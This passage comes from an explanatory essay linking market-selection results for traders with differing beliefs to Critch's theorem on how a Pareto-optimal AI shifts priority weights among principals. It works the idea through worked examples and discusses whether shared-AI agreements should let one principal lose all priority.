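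Accurate traders fare better here than Tomas did. Traders' restrictions are *nested* if, of any two traders, one can trade everything the other can. If restrictions are nested and all traders have correct beliefs and the same discount factor, they all survive. When Guerdjikova and Quiggin allow repeated trading, the condition for survival becomes much more complicated and can depend on more than the traders' beliefs, discount factors and restrictions, but they report that their main conclusions still hold.

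Their results also mean that access to new assets can ruin someone. If an employer replaces a guaranteed pension with an account that the worker must invest, the worker can make bets that were previously impossible. The worker will vanish unless their beliefs about the newly tradable states are at least as accurate as those of the people already trading. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare criterion for judging whether anyone should prevent such bets.

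### Private information

Having private information is different from having better beliefs, because prices can reveal the information to other traders. Suppose only Anna hears a reliable weather forecast. While she is poor, her purchases of wet tickets barely affect the price, so she keeps her advantage. If she becomes rich, her purchases move the price and Bruno can work out what she heard, which can make her information less profitable.

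*Market Selection and Asymmetric Information* (Mailath and Sandroni, 2000) models three rational traders who sometimes receive a signal about next period's dividends. The three have correct beliefs and logarithmic utility, and learn from prices. A fourth trader, the noise trader, has random beliefs, and its trades make prices harder to interpret. Mailath and Sandroni assume that the noise trader's share of wealth is constant. When this share is small, prices eventually reveal every signal and all three rational traders survive. When it is large, prices reveal much less, and a rational trader vanishes if they receive the signal sufficiently less often than a rival.

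Between these extremes, how often a trader is informed can matter less than whether they are ever the only one informed. Suppose Bruno receives the signal only when Anna does, Anna sometimes receives it alone, and Clara receives it rarely but always alone. Bruno vanishes, even if he is informed almost all the time, while Anna and Clara survive. Bruno can always infer Anna's signals from prices when her wealth is above a certain level, but Clara's exclusive signals repeatedly bring it below that level. Anna then sometimes knows something that Bruno cannot infer, and he never knows anything that she doesn't. If Clara never received the signal, Anna would eventually become rich enough for prices to reveal everything, and Bruno would survive.

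Mailath and Sandroni describe these results as examples, not a general theory, because they depend on logarithmic utility. In the same model, a trader with incorrect beliefs would always lose to one with correct beliefs. In a related model by Emanuela Sciubba, where traders have to pay for information, uninformed traders also do not vanish.

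## Why do an AI's priority weights follow the same law?

An AI's priority weights follow the same law as traders' wealth because both come from maximising a weighted sum of expected utilities, with each person's expectation calculated from their own beliefs. If an AI's principals disagree about what it will observe, a Pareto-optimal policy multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to the AI's observations. Critch (2017) proved this theorem in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and Critch and Russell (2017) restated it with a fuller proof in *Servant of Many Masters*.

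Critch had in mind two countries that could either share one powerful AI or build one each. If they can't agree on what a shared AI should do, they may race to build their own, which would leave less time to make either system safe. A couple who buy a domestic robot also have to agree on what it should do.

### One AI and two principals

In Critch's model, the principals choose a policy for the AI before it observes anything. The policy specifies what the AI will do after every possible history of observations and actions, over a fixed number of steps. The principals agree about which actions and observations are possible, but may disagree about how the world works and so about how likely each observation is. Each principal also has a utility function that values a whole course of events and need not be a sum of daily utilities. The results hold for any number of principals, but two are enough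 to show the argument.

If the principals had the same beliefs, they could use a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises it as saying that if the individuals and the planner all maximise expected utility, and the planner respects unanimous preferences, then the planner must be a utilitarian. A utilitarian planner maximises a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, so the principals would only have to negotiate one fixed weight each, and the AI could use those weights for ever.

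Critch and Russell show with an example that fixed weights no longer work when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that can give a whole cake to either of them or cut it in half for them to share. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

Suppose they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. If the robot always cut the cake in half, each would get 20, so both prefer the bet.

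Suppose the robot uses fixed weights, r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob. Once it has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and cutting it in half scores 20. The robot will give Alice the whole cake only if r is at least 2/3, and will give it to Bob only if r is at most 1/3. Under the bet, Alice gets the whole cake if it is one colour and Bob gets it if it is the other, so no value of r can produce the bet. Every value leaves at least one of them with an expected utility of 20 or less.

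Averaging their beliefs first would not help. The robot would then start by giving red a 50% chance, but it sees the colour before it divides the cake, so it would make the same choices as before. Economists had studied this difficulty long before Critch, including Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in their 1979 paper *The impossibility of Bayesian group decision making with separate aggregation of beliefs and values*.

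### The proof

The proof starts with a graph in which each policy is a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. The AI can also pick between policies at random before it starts. A random choice between two policies gives a point on the straight line between theirs, so the attainable points fill a convex polygon.

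A Pareto-optimal policy must lie on the upper-right edge of this polygon. Through any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that has no attainable point beyond it. All points on such a line have the same value of w₁x + w₂y, for some weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and add up to one. The policy therefore maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂],

where E₁ is an expectation under Alice's beliefs and E₂ is one under Bob's.

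Conversely, a policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal if both weights are positive, because any change that helped one principal without hurting the other would raise the sum. Critch and Russell also allow a weight of zero, which is a small error under their definition of Pareto optimality. For example, a robot that gave Bob no weight could maximise the sum while throwing away things that he wanted and Alice did not.

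We can combine the two principals' problems into one. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin before the AI starts, and the AI never sees the result. With probability w₁, the coin selects Alice, which means the world works as she believes and the AI's payoff is her utility. Otherwise it selects Bob, with his beliefs and his utility. The AI's expected payoff is then the weighted sum above, so a policy that maximises that sum is optimal for a single decision-maker who is unsure how the coin landed.

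Such a decision-maker learns about the coin from what it observes. Let o be the AI's observations so far and a its actions, and let P₁(o|a) be the probability that Alice gave to those observations if the AI took those actions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin selected Alice is now

w₁P₁(o|a) / [w₁P₁(o|a) + w₂P₂(o|a)].

The actions themselves provide no evidence about the coin, because the AI follows the same policy however it landed.

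An optimal policy for a single decision-maker must also be optimal from each point onwards, after any history that could occur. The AI's next action must therefore maximise its expected payoff given the new probabilities. The denominator is the same for every action, so the AI can ignore it and maximise

w₁P₁(o|a) × E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o|a) × E₂[U₂],

where each expectation now takes account of the observations so far and the action under consideration. Conversely, a policy that does this at every step, working backwards from the last, maximises the original sum.

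The AI must therefore use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that principal, and multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal gave to what the AI has observed. If the principals have the same beliefs, the AI multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes, which is Harsanyi's result.

In the cake example, suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. A red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so their shares of the total become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. A green cake reverses the weights, and Bob gets it all, as the bet requires. The table gives the best policy for other starting weights.

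| Alice's starting weight | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 0.05 to 0.18 | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 0.18 to 0.82 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.82 to 0.95 | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 0.95 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

Accuracy changes the ratio of the weights, but the starting weights still count. If Alice starts with a weight of 0.03, Bob gets the cake even when it is red. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Critch, therefore simplified the result in describing it as requiring the agent to favour whoever's beliefs were more accurate.

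The weights also depend only on what the AI observes. A disagreement between Alice and Bob about something that never affects its observations, such as what happens in a distant galaxy, would not change their weights. An observation can change the weights even if nobody cares about it for its own sake. Neither principal cares about the cake's colour, but with equal weights, a robot that could not see the colour would cut the cake in half, giving each principal 20 units of utility instead of an expected 27. Each would therefore give up as much as 7 units to have the robot check the colour.

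Nobody has to believe in the coin, which Critch calls a fiction because it assumes that if Alice is right about the world, her wishes are also the right ones to satisfy. He suggests that a person who in effect made decisions this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question, when they were only giving more weight to the values that came with the better predictions.

### The same equation as for traders

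Suppose the AI's only task is to divide a fixed supply of bread between Anna and Bruno each day. Principal i gets utility uᵢ(c) from eating c loaves and has discount factor βᵢ. After a history h on day t, the AI's weight for principal i is wᵢpᵢ(h), where pᵢ(h) is the probability that principal gave to the history. The AI therefore chooses the division that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(h)βᵢᵗuᵢ(cᵢ).

The best division satisfies the traders' first-order condition, with w in place of λ:

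wᵢβᵢᵗpᵢ(h)uᵢ′(cᵢ) = wⱼβⱼᵗpⱼ(h)uⱼ′(cⱼ).

The conditions match because a complete market and a Pareto-optimal AI solve the same problem.

QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* analyzes both versions, one where a planner collects and redistributes everyone's income and one where people trade in a complete market, for two people with logarithmic utility and the same discount factor. If the planner uses the right weights, each person consumes the same amount in both versions after every history. Each person's share of the total weight is also their share of consumption and of wealth.

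If Anna and Bruno start with equal weights, the earlier table of their wealth therefore also shows their priority weights. With other utility functions, the weights still follow the same rule, but a principal's share of the weight may differ from their share of the bread. In the cake example, Alice gets the whole cake with a weight of 0.9.

Traders and principals get their starting weights in different ways. In a market, starting weights depend on what people own and what others will pay for it. In QuantEcon's example, two people split a fixed total each period, and the first person's share is random. The first person expects that share to average 1/2, while the second expects it to average 5/7. The second person's belief raises the price of claims on the first person's income, so the first starts with 10/17, or about 59%, of the weight. An AI's principals have no such market, so they must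 set their starting weights by bargaining.

Beker and Espino (2007), in *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, show that a planner dividing a good among people with different beliefs needs to know only the current state, each person's current beliefs about the chances of future states, and the likelihood ratios of the beliefs they started with, rather than the whole history. An AI that divided bread could likewise keep one running number per principal, along with the principals' updated beliefs. In general, it may have to remember more, because Critch's utility functions can depend on the whole course of events.

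Critch and Russell discuss earlier work on social choice, bargaining and multi-objective planning, but not the economics of market selection, which had used the same weighted sum for years. Their theorem is more general in some ways, because an AI's actions can change both the world and what it observes, whereas in the models of traders no one's actions affect the weather. The AI may also never see the true state of the world directly. *Complete Class*, an essay on the foundations of decision theory, derives a version of Critch's result from theorems in statistics about decision rules that no other rule improves on.

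### Why everyone signs

Each principal expects to gain weight relative to the others. If the cake is red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's rises by a factor of 9, and if it is green, it falls by the same factor. By her own beliefs, Alice expects the logarithm of the ratio to change by

0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 0.8 ln 9 ≈ 1.76.

Bob expects it to fall by 1.76, which is a gain for him. In general, principal i expects the logarithm of their weight relative to principal j's to rise by

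Σₒ pᵢ(o) ln[pᵢ(o)/pⱼ(o)] = D(pᵢ‖pⱼ),

where the sum is over possible observations. This is the relative entropy of j's belief, with i's belief in place of the truth, so it is positive unless both principals make the same predictions. Anna and Bruno each expect to gain about 0.02 a day on the other. Over 100 days, each expects a typical history to leave them with between seven and eight times as much weight as the other.

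The principals ultimately want utility, and each expects to do well on that too. Their expectations cannot both be right. Alice and Bob expect a total utility of 54 from the bet, but whatever the colour, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Cutting the cake in half would have given them a total of 40.

Pareto optimality alone does not guarantee that both will sign. As Critch points out, a policy of serving Alice and ignoring Bob is also Pareto-optimal. Bob will sign only if he expects to do at least as well as he would without an agreement. For example, if he could get an expected utility of 22 on his own, he would reject the policy that gives him 18.

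They may also want a compromise that no choice of weights singles out. Suppose they want Alice to expect 28 and Bob to expect 22.5, which is halfway between two rows of the table. The robot can achieve this by tossing a fair coin at the start to choose between the two policies. But the weights that make this optimal, 9/11 for Alice and 2/11 for Bob, make both policies and every mixture of them equally good, so the agreement would have to specify the coin toss as well as the weights. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly, so that each choice of weights leads to a single outcome.

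### An experiment on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) appears to contain the only implementation of the theorem so far. It used FrozenLake, a simulation in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid towards a goal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach one square and believed that every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach another square and believed that each move had a 20% chance of sending it to the wrong neighbouring square.

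The agent could always see where it was, so only the result of the imaginary coin flip was hidden from it. Desai and colleagues solved the combined problem with *point-based value iteration*, which finds good plans for a sample of possible beliefs and uses them to choose actions at all the others. Here a belief is a division of weight between the two principals, and the sample contained 331 of them.

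The agent first acted in a world where moves always succeeded. It headed for Principal 2's goal, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned and went to Principal 1's. Each success multiplies the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes multiply it by about 6. Those successes would not have surprised Principal 2 much, since eight in a row would happen about 17% of the time even if each move had a 20% chance of failing, as Principal 2 believed.

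In another run, moves could fail, and the first one did. Principal 1 had given failure a probability of zero, so their weight fell to zero permanently, and the agent went to Principal 2's goal.

Desai and colleagues also asked when a losing principal might be tempted to stop cooperating. At each point in the two runs, they simulated 100 continuations in the world the loser believed in and recorded the loser's average reward. In the first run, Principal 2 would have remained optimistic until the agent turned, because they expected that a move would soon fail and restore their weight. In the second run, Principal 1 would have lost hope after a single move.

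The weights behaved as the theorem predicts in these runs, but the runs did not test whether the method would work on a realistic problem, because the grid was small and the agent had exact descriptions of both principals' beliefs and goals. A conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* objected to the name because the agent planned with models it already had and did not learn from rewards.

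### Known beliefs, honest reports and binding promises

The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians with a common prior must agree once their current beliefs are common knowledge, so the principals must have started with different priors. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that a common prior is unlikely even between two people, so lasting disagreement is a reasonable assumption.

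The assumption that the principals have nothing left to learn from each other is less reasonable. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not, she should want to know about it before she bets against him. Critch suggests that she might accept a lower starting weight in return for the information, but leaves open how to arrange such a trade. The agreement also ignores what the principals later learn on their own, because the AI updates their initial beliefs only on what it observes itself. If Bob changes his mind because of something he reads that the AI does not see, his weight still depends on his original forecast.

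Another difficulty is that principals may lie about their beliefs. The cake example shows that they can gain by lying, although one of the conference's reviewers thought they would have no reason to, because the AI rewards accurate predictions. Suppose the starting weights are equal, Bob is honest, and Alice says the chance of red is 50% when she thinks it is 90%. If the cake is red, her share of the weight rises to 5/6, so she still gets the whole cake. If it is green, her share falls only to about 0.36, just above the 1/3 at which Bob would get the whole cake, so the robot cuts it in half. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob, by his own beliefs, expects 18.

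Alice gains because she cares about what the AI does, and extra weight helps her only if it changes the AI's decision. She has more weight than she needs when the cake is red, so she trades some of it for weight when the cake is green. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) avoids this problem in a different setting, where language models stake points on their predictions. Each model's payoff depends on how its score compares with a benchmark set by the others, and it does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. The proof requires that participants care only about this payoff, which is not true of principals who also care about the AI's decisions. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems he did not solve.

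Finally, the principals must remain bound by the policy. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing from the agreement and would like to leave it. He cannot persuade Alice to renegotiate, because any change that helped him would hurt her. More generally, if the principals update their beliefs only on what the AI observes, the rest of the policy stays Pareto-optimal after every history, so they will never all agree to replace it. But a losing principal could act alone, for example by switching the AI off or building another. Critch and Russell accept that such an agreement works only if the principals are still willing to honour it after they know who has won. Complete-market models make the same assumption about traders. In QuantEcon's version, everyone trades once, before the first period, and an unspecified authority then forces them to deliver what they promised.

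## What do the market results predict for those weights?

If one principal keeps predicting the AI's observations better than the others, that principal ends up with nearly all the priority weight. If nobody's model is correct, the weight goes to whoever is least wrong. Attitudes to risk don't affect the weights, but they affect how much each principal receives.

Critch proved that, after any history, each principal's weight must be their starting weight multiplied by the probability they gave to the AI's observations. Probability theory then determines how the weights behave over many observations, whatever the principals want. The market results add predictions about what the principals receive. These predictions are theorems only if the AI's task, like a market's, is to divide a steady supply of something that each principal wants for themselves. For other tasks they are inferences, and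 some of them fail.

### Does one principal end up with all the weight?

Suppose Anna and Bruno share an AI that sees the weather, and start with equal weights. The chance of rain is 0.6, as Anna believes, and Bruno puts it at 0.5. The ratio of her weight to his grows as the ratio of their wealth did, so her share of the weight tends to one. With any number of principals who have fixed beliefs about independent observations, if one has a lower relative entropy than all the others, that principal's share tends to one.

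Being right also gives Anna some protection from bad luck. On any day, the expected ratio of Bruno's weight to hers after the next observation equals the current ratio, because 0.6 × (0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × (0.5/0.4) = 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of Bruno's weight ever reaching ten times Anna's is at most 10%. Bruno can make the same calculation with his own beliefs, so when they sign the agreement, each thinks the chance of ever falling that far behind is at most 10%.

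The shift can be fast. An AI that saw one relevant outcome a minute would take under five hours to collect the 265 observations that Anna needs for a 95% chance of being ahead. But as with the investors who disagreed about economic growth, observing more often speeds up the shift only if each outcome provides separate evidence.

A large lead is slow to reverse. Suppose that after 1,000 days the climate changes and the chance of rain becomes 0.5, so that Bruno's forecast is now correct. By then Anna typically has more than 500 million times his weight, and he needs about another 990 days to catch up. Until he does, the AI gives priority to Anna, even though her forecast is now the worse one.

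More than one principal can keep some of the weight if the principals learn and come to agree quickly enough. Easley and colleagues proved this for traders, and the result carries over to principals. Hugo, whose three models include the truth, would therefore keep a quarter of the weight against Anna.

Ines, who considers every possible chance of rain, learns too slowly for this and would eventually lose almost all her weight to Anna. If two principals are still learning and both allow for the truth, the one with fewer unknown numbers to estimate gains weight at the other's expense, as happens with wealth among the Bayesian traders that Blume and Easley describe. The AI would eventually give almost no weight to the principal who had allowed for more possibilities, although by then the two would make nearly identical forecasts.

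### When no principal is right

Now suppose the true chance of rain is 0.5, and the principals are Lena, who believes it is 0.4, and Marek, who believes it is 0.7. Lena's belief is closer to the truth, so her share of the weight tends to one. In the market, the price started at the average of their beliefs, which was more accurate than either belief. Whether the AI ever uses such an average depends on what the principals want.

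If Lena and Marek want different things, the AI judges Lena's interests by her beliefs and Marek's by his, without forming a forecast of its own. If they want exactly the same thing, the AI acts on a weighted average of their forecasts, using their current weights. But the weights keep changing, so the average doesn't stay accurate.

Suppose Lena and Marek both want the AI to protect a crop they own together. Covering the crop costs 45 a day, and a wet day without the cover causes 100 of damage. Since the true chance of rain is 0.5, the AI should use the cover. At first it does, because equal weights give an average forecast of 0.55. But after about 24 days of typical weather, Lena's share of the weight passes five sixths and the average forecast falls below 0.45. The AI then stops using the cover, which costs the principals an average of 5 a day. Gathering evidence has made its decision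 worse because Lena's and Marek's opposite errors no longer balance, an effect Massari describes in markets.

Results about traders who follow the price suggest a way to keep that benefit. The AI could calculate the weighted average of the principals' forecasts each day, and the principals could agree in advance to adjust their forecasts towards it. The principals' weights change by the same rule as the wealth of traders with logarithmic utility, whatever the principals' own utilities, so Dindo and Massari's calculations apply here. If Lena and Marek each gave the average a weight of 0.8 in their adjusted forecasts, both would keep some priority and the average forecast would stay close to the truth. Critch's model allows such beliefs. But the principals would have to accept that the average contains information they lack, and Critch assumes they have already learned all they want to from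 each other.

If two principals are equally wrong, as Lena and Nora were, the weight would swing between them forever. But an AI may not run long enough for the weight to swing back. One principal could then have almost no priority for most of the time the AI runs, even though both forecast equally well.

### What each principal receives

Suppose the AI divides a fixed budget between Anna and Bruno in every period, and they have the same discount factor and relative risk aversion γ. The ratio of their budget shares is then the ratio of their weights raised to the power 1/γ, as it was for traders' consumption. The table shows Anna's share after three possible runs of weather. A typical run has 60 wet days in every 100.

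| Observations | Anna's share of the weight | Of the budget, γ = 0.5 | Of the budget, γ = 1 | Of the budget, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, of which 60 wet | 88.2% | 98.2% | 88.2% | 66.2% |
| 100, of which 50 wet | 11.5% | 1.7% | 11.5% | 33.6% |
| 500, of which 300 wet | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96.6% |

After a typical run of 100 observations, Bruno has only 12% of the weight, but with γ = 3 he still gets a third of the budget. Cautious principals dislike the risk of ending up with very little, so an efficient agreement between them contains smaller bets. With γ = 0.5, the principals are happy to take large risks, and the same weight leaves Bruno with less than 2% of the budget.

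If their attitudes differ, caution on either side moderates the outcome. Suppose they start with equal shares of the budget and have the same typical run of 100 observations. Anna gets 76% if her γ is 3 and Bruno's is 1, and 71% if hers is 1 and his is 3. In the long run, the loser's own γ determines how fast the loser's share shrinks.

Caution can't prevent the loss altogether. Blume and Easley's theorem about which traders vanish covers every Pareto-optimal allocation of a bounded supply, so it applies directly to an AI with this task. Massari's exact condition for a trader to vanish also applies. If principals are equally patient and have the standard kind of utility, a principal's share of a fixed budget tends to zero exactly when their share of the weight does.

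### Choices that cannot be divided

Many of an AI's decisions are not like dividing a budget. In Critch and Russell's cake example, a whole cake is worth 30 and half is worth 20, so the robot gives one person the whole cake only when that person's share of the weight reaches two thirds.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree less strongly than before. The robot sees two coloured lights before it divides the cake. Alice thinks each light has a 60% chance of being red, Bob thinks each has a 60% chance of being green, and both think the lights are independent. They start with equal weights. After one red light, Alice's share of the weight is 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the robot would cut the cake in half if it had to decide then. Neither Alice nor Bob would want to bet the cake on a single light. Alice, for instance, would expect only 0.6 × 30 = 18 from that bet, and half a cake is worth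 20.

A second red light raises the ratio of their weights to 1.5² = 2.25 and Alice's share of the total weight to 0.69, so she gets the whole cake. If the lights are different colours, the weights are equal again and the two share the cake. Alice expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4 from this policy by her own beliefs. She accepts a 16% chance of getting no cake in return for an expected gain of 0.4, and so does Bob.

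Now suppose the robot divides a new cake every day and sees one new light each time. If red and green are in fact equally likely, Alice and Bob are equally wrong. Yet on day 100 there is a 92% chance that one of them gets the whole cake, because the robot cuts it in half only if it has seen exactly 50 lights of each colour.

When a choice is indivisible, a principal with a modest lead in weight can therefore win completely. The weights can also shift for some time before the agent's choice changes. On the frozen lake, for example, the agent that Desai and colleagues tested turned round only after eight successful moves.

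### When a small weight is enough

A principal with almost no weight may still do well if the winner wants the same things, unlike a trader with almost no wealth, who can consume almost nothing. Suppose Anna and Bruno's AI divides its budget between clean water, which they both use, and private goods for each of them. Each principal's utility is half the logarithm of spending on water plus half the logarithm of spending on their own private goods. The best policy spends half of the budget on water, whatever the weights. As Bruno's weight falls toward zero, so does spending on his private goods, but he still has as much water as before.

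The opposite can happen when principals' interests conflict. A trader cannot consume less than nothing, which limits how badly they can do. An AI that gives nearly all its weight to one country might take actions that a rival country considers much worse than receiving nothing. Market models don't cover this case, because their traders don't care what anyone else consumes.

The winner may also have limited wants. Suppose there are ten loaves a day and Anna has no use for more than six. The AI then gives Bruno at least four as long as he has any weight. If an event he had thought impossible reduced his weight to exactly zero, the AI would have no reason to give him the bread instead of throwing it away.

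With other utilities, a principal can lose everything while still having a substantial weight. If there is one loaf a day and both principals get utility ln(1 + c) from eating c loaves, the AI stops feeding Bruno as soon as Anna's weight is twice his. In typical weather this takes about 34 days.

### What the AI gets to observe

Disagreements about things the AI never observes don't change the weights. If Bob is wrong about whether a store of nuclear waste will leak in 500 years, for example, the AI will use his mistaken belief to judge his interests for as long as it runs. An incomplete market has the same problem with any question that no security pays out on.

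The AI's actions also affect which predictions it tests, whereas the traders in the market models don't affect whether it rains. Suppose Alice and Bob both want an AI to cure as many of ten patients as possible. They agree that the usual treatment cures half of all patients. Bob believes a new treatment cures 90%, and Alice believes it cures 10%.

If Alice is right, trying the new treatment on even one patient loses an average of 0.4 cures. If Bob is right, the new treatment can add at most 0.4 cures per patient, or 4 in all. The AI should therefore never try it if Bob's share of the weight is below 1/11, or about 9%. It then learns nothing about the new treatment, so Bob gains no weight from his prediction even if he is right. With 1,000 patients, the same argument rules out a trial only if his share is below about 0.1%. An AI that expects to run longer therefore has more reason to test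 the beliefs of principals with little weight.

Principals can also lose weight over facts that don't matter to any decision. Critch and Russell give the example of a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer matters for settling the bet, but neither Alice nor Bob would base an important decision on it. If Alice is 90% sure of 1958 and Bob is 90% sure of 1959, an AI that learns it was 1958 must multiply the ratio of her weight to his by 9. Anna would typically need 109 days of weather to gain that much on Bruno.

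An AI with a camera observes a huge number of such facts. Suppose one principal's model predicts each pixel better than another's by a hundred-thousandth of a nat, and the errors in different pixels are independent. Over a million-pixel image, the advantage averages 10 nats, which multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 22,000. Real pixels are not independent, so this overstates the effect. But the example suggests that if the principals' beliefs covered everything the AI saw, their priority could depend mainly on who better predicted sensor noise.

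Each principal also has only one weight for all subjects. Suppose Alice gains 0.05 nats a month on Bob by predicting medical results, and Bob gains 0.02 nats a day on Alice by predicting the weather. Bob gains about 0.6 nats a month, twelve times as much as Alice. He therefore eventually gains priority in medical decisions too, and the AI will judge the treatments he prefers by his own, less accurate medical beliefs. In a market, Bob could also spend his winnings from weather bets on whatever he liked, but his medical beliefs would not decide how other people's money was spent.

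### Time and growth

Critch's theorem covers an AI that runs for a fixed number of steps, so the AI may stop before the long-run results apply. After 25 observations, Anna typically has about 62% of the weight, with a 27% chance of having less than half. Over such a short run, the starting weights matter more than accuracy. If the principals had agreed on starting weights of 80% for Bruno and 20% for Anna, Bruno would still have about 71% after a typical run of 25 observations.

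When principals differ in patience, their weights are a poor guide to what the AI will do. In Critch's model, a principal's discount factor reduces the value they place on later outcomes, but it is part of their utility function, not their weight. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI whose principals agree about how the world works but have different discount factors. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at any time, which costs each of them $1 million in that year and raises their earnings to $6 million a year afterwards. Alice's yearly discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

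Alice wants to expand at once, and Bob never wants to expand. The policy with the highest total utility is to wait two years and then expand, even though nothing about the hotel changes in that time. If the expansion is put off for a year, Alice loses 2/3 of a million and Bob gains 5/3 of a million, as each of them values it at the time. The AI should therefore expand once Alice's interests count at least 2.5 times as much as Bob's. Their interests count equally at first, but Alice's discount factor is twice Bob's, so the ratio doubles every year, to 2 after one year and 4 after two.

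Bahmani and colleagues also show that in the long run such an AI does whatever is best for the most patient principal, and considers the next most patient only when several actions are equally good for the first.

When principals differ in both patience and accuracy, one can have the higher priority weight while another receives more of the benefits. Suppose Anna forecasts more accurately but Bruno is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.98 per period to her 0.95. Both have logarithmic utility and start with equal weights. After 1,000 periods with typical weather, Anna has more than 500 million times Bruno's priority weight, but the AI gives Bruno about 57,000 times as much bread. As in the market, his patience outweighs his worse forecasts. Predicting what principals receive therefore requires the traders' survival index, not just the weights.

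Growth in the AI's resources doesn't affect the weights either, but it can change who benefits. When Anna has γ = 3 and Bruno has γ = 1, a typical run of 100 observations leaves her with 76% of a fixed budget, but only 24% of a budget that grows tenfold over the run. She gets about three times as much as she would from the fixed budget, but each further unit is worth much less to her than to Bruno, so most of the increase goes to him. If the budget kept growing quickly enough, Anna's share of it would tend to zero even as her share of the weight tended to one.

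## Should an agreement let one principal lose all priority?

An agreement probably shouldn't let one principal lose all priority if each principal wants a share of something for themselves. Each expects to lose little by guaranteeing everyone a small share, and the guarantee protects whoever turns out to be wrong. They would expect to lose more from a ban on all bets, and a ban could do harm if it led them to build rival AIs instead of sharing one.

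### The case for letting the bets run

Alice and Bob are each 90% sure of a different colour, so both expect 27 from betting the cake and only 20 from a robot that always cuts it in half. A designer who built that robot would overrule the preference they share, without knowing which of them was wrong about the colour.

Critch and Russell also worry that principals who dislike the terms of a shared AI will race to build their own. Suppose Alice and Bob could each build a robot, and the first to finish would get the cake. Both think the rush has a 10% chance of ruining the cake, and each is 80% sure of finishing first. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, so each expects 0.9 × 0.8 × 30 = 21.6 from the race. Both would rather race than accept half a cake, but they would accept the bet instead of racing.

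| Arrangement | What each expects, by their own beliefs | Total for both, by any single belief |
|---|---|---|
| Half each | 20 | 40 |
| Bet on the colour | 27 | 30 |
| Race | 21.6 | 27 |

The last column applies the same belief to both people. It doesn't matter which belief, because one person's chance of winning is always the other's chance of losing.

### Agreeing for different reasons

The usual defence of the bet is the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the principle ignores people's reasons. When people agree on an option but not on why it is better, Mongin calls their agreement *spurious unanimity* and argues that it has no moral force.

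Blume and colleagues illustrate the idea with a plan to renovate the pedestrian mall in Ithaca. Half the town wants it because they expect crowds of tourists to bring business. The other half wants it because they expect a more pleasant town centre without the crowds. Everyone supports the plan, even though they all know it will disappoint half the town.

Mongin does not assume that anyone is irrational. Alice and Bob may each have sensible grounds for their forecasts, but their reasons for betting contradict each other, and each signs believing that the deal harms the other. Alice believes the bet gives Bob an expected 3, when half a cake would have given him 20, and Bob believes the same about Alice.

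Mongin also distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide. A unanimous decision may deserve respect because people are entitled to govern themselves, even if the preferences behind it prove nothing about their welfare. So an AI's designer cannot justify the bet merely by saying that both principals want it, but that doesn't mean anyone should stop them from signing the agreement.

### Three ways to judge the bet

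*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) keeps the Pareto principle but adds a condition. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it under their own beliefs and some single belief exists under which they would all prefer it. The cake bet is not an improvement on an equal split, because Alice would prefer the bet only if the chance of red were above two thirds, and Bob only if it were below one third.

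A pure bet cannot pass this test. A cautious person who starts with the same amount in every state will prefer a bet only if they expect to end up with more. If everyone used the same belief, they would all have to expect more, which is impossible because the bet only redistributes a fixed total.

Deals that share risk can pass even if the parties disagree. In one of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, an inventor thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but is unwilling to risk $1 million of her own. Success would bring in $10 million, so an investor who puts the chance at 30% supplies the money for half the profits. The deal passes because both would still want it if they both believed the chance was 90%.

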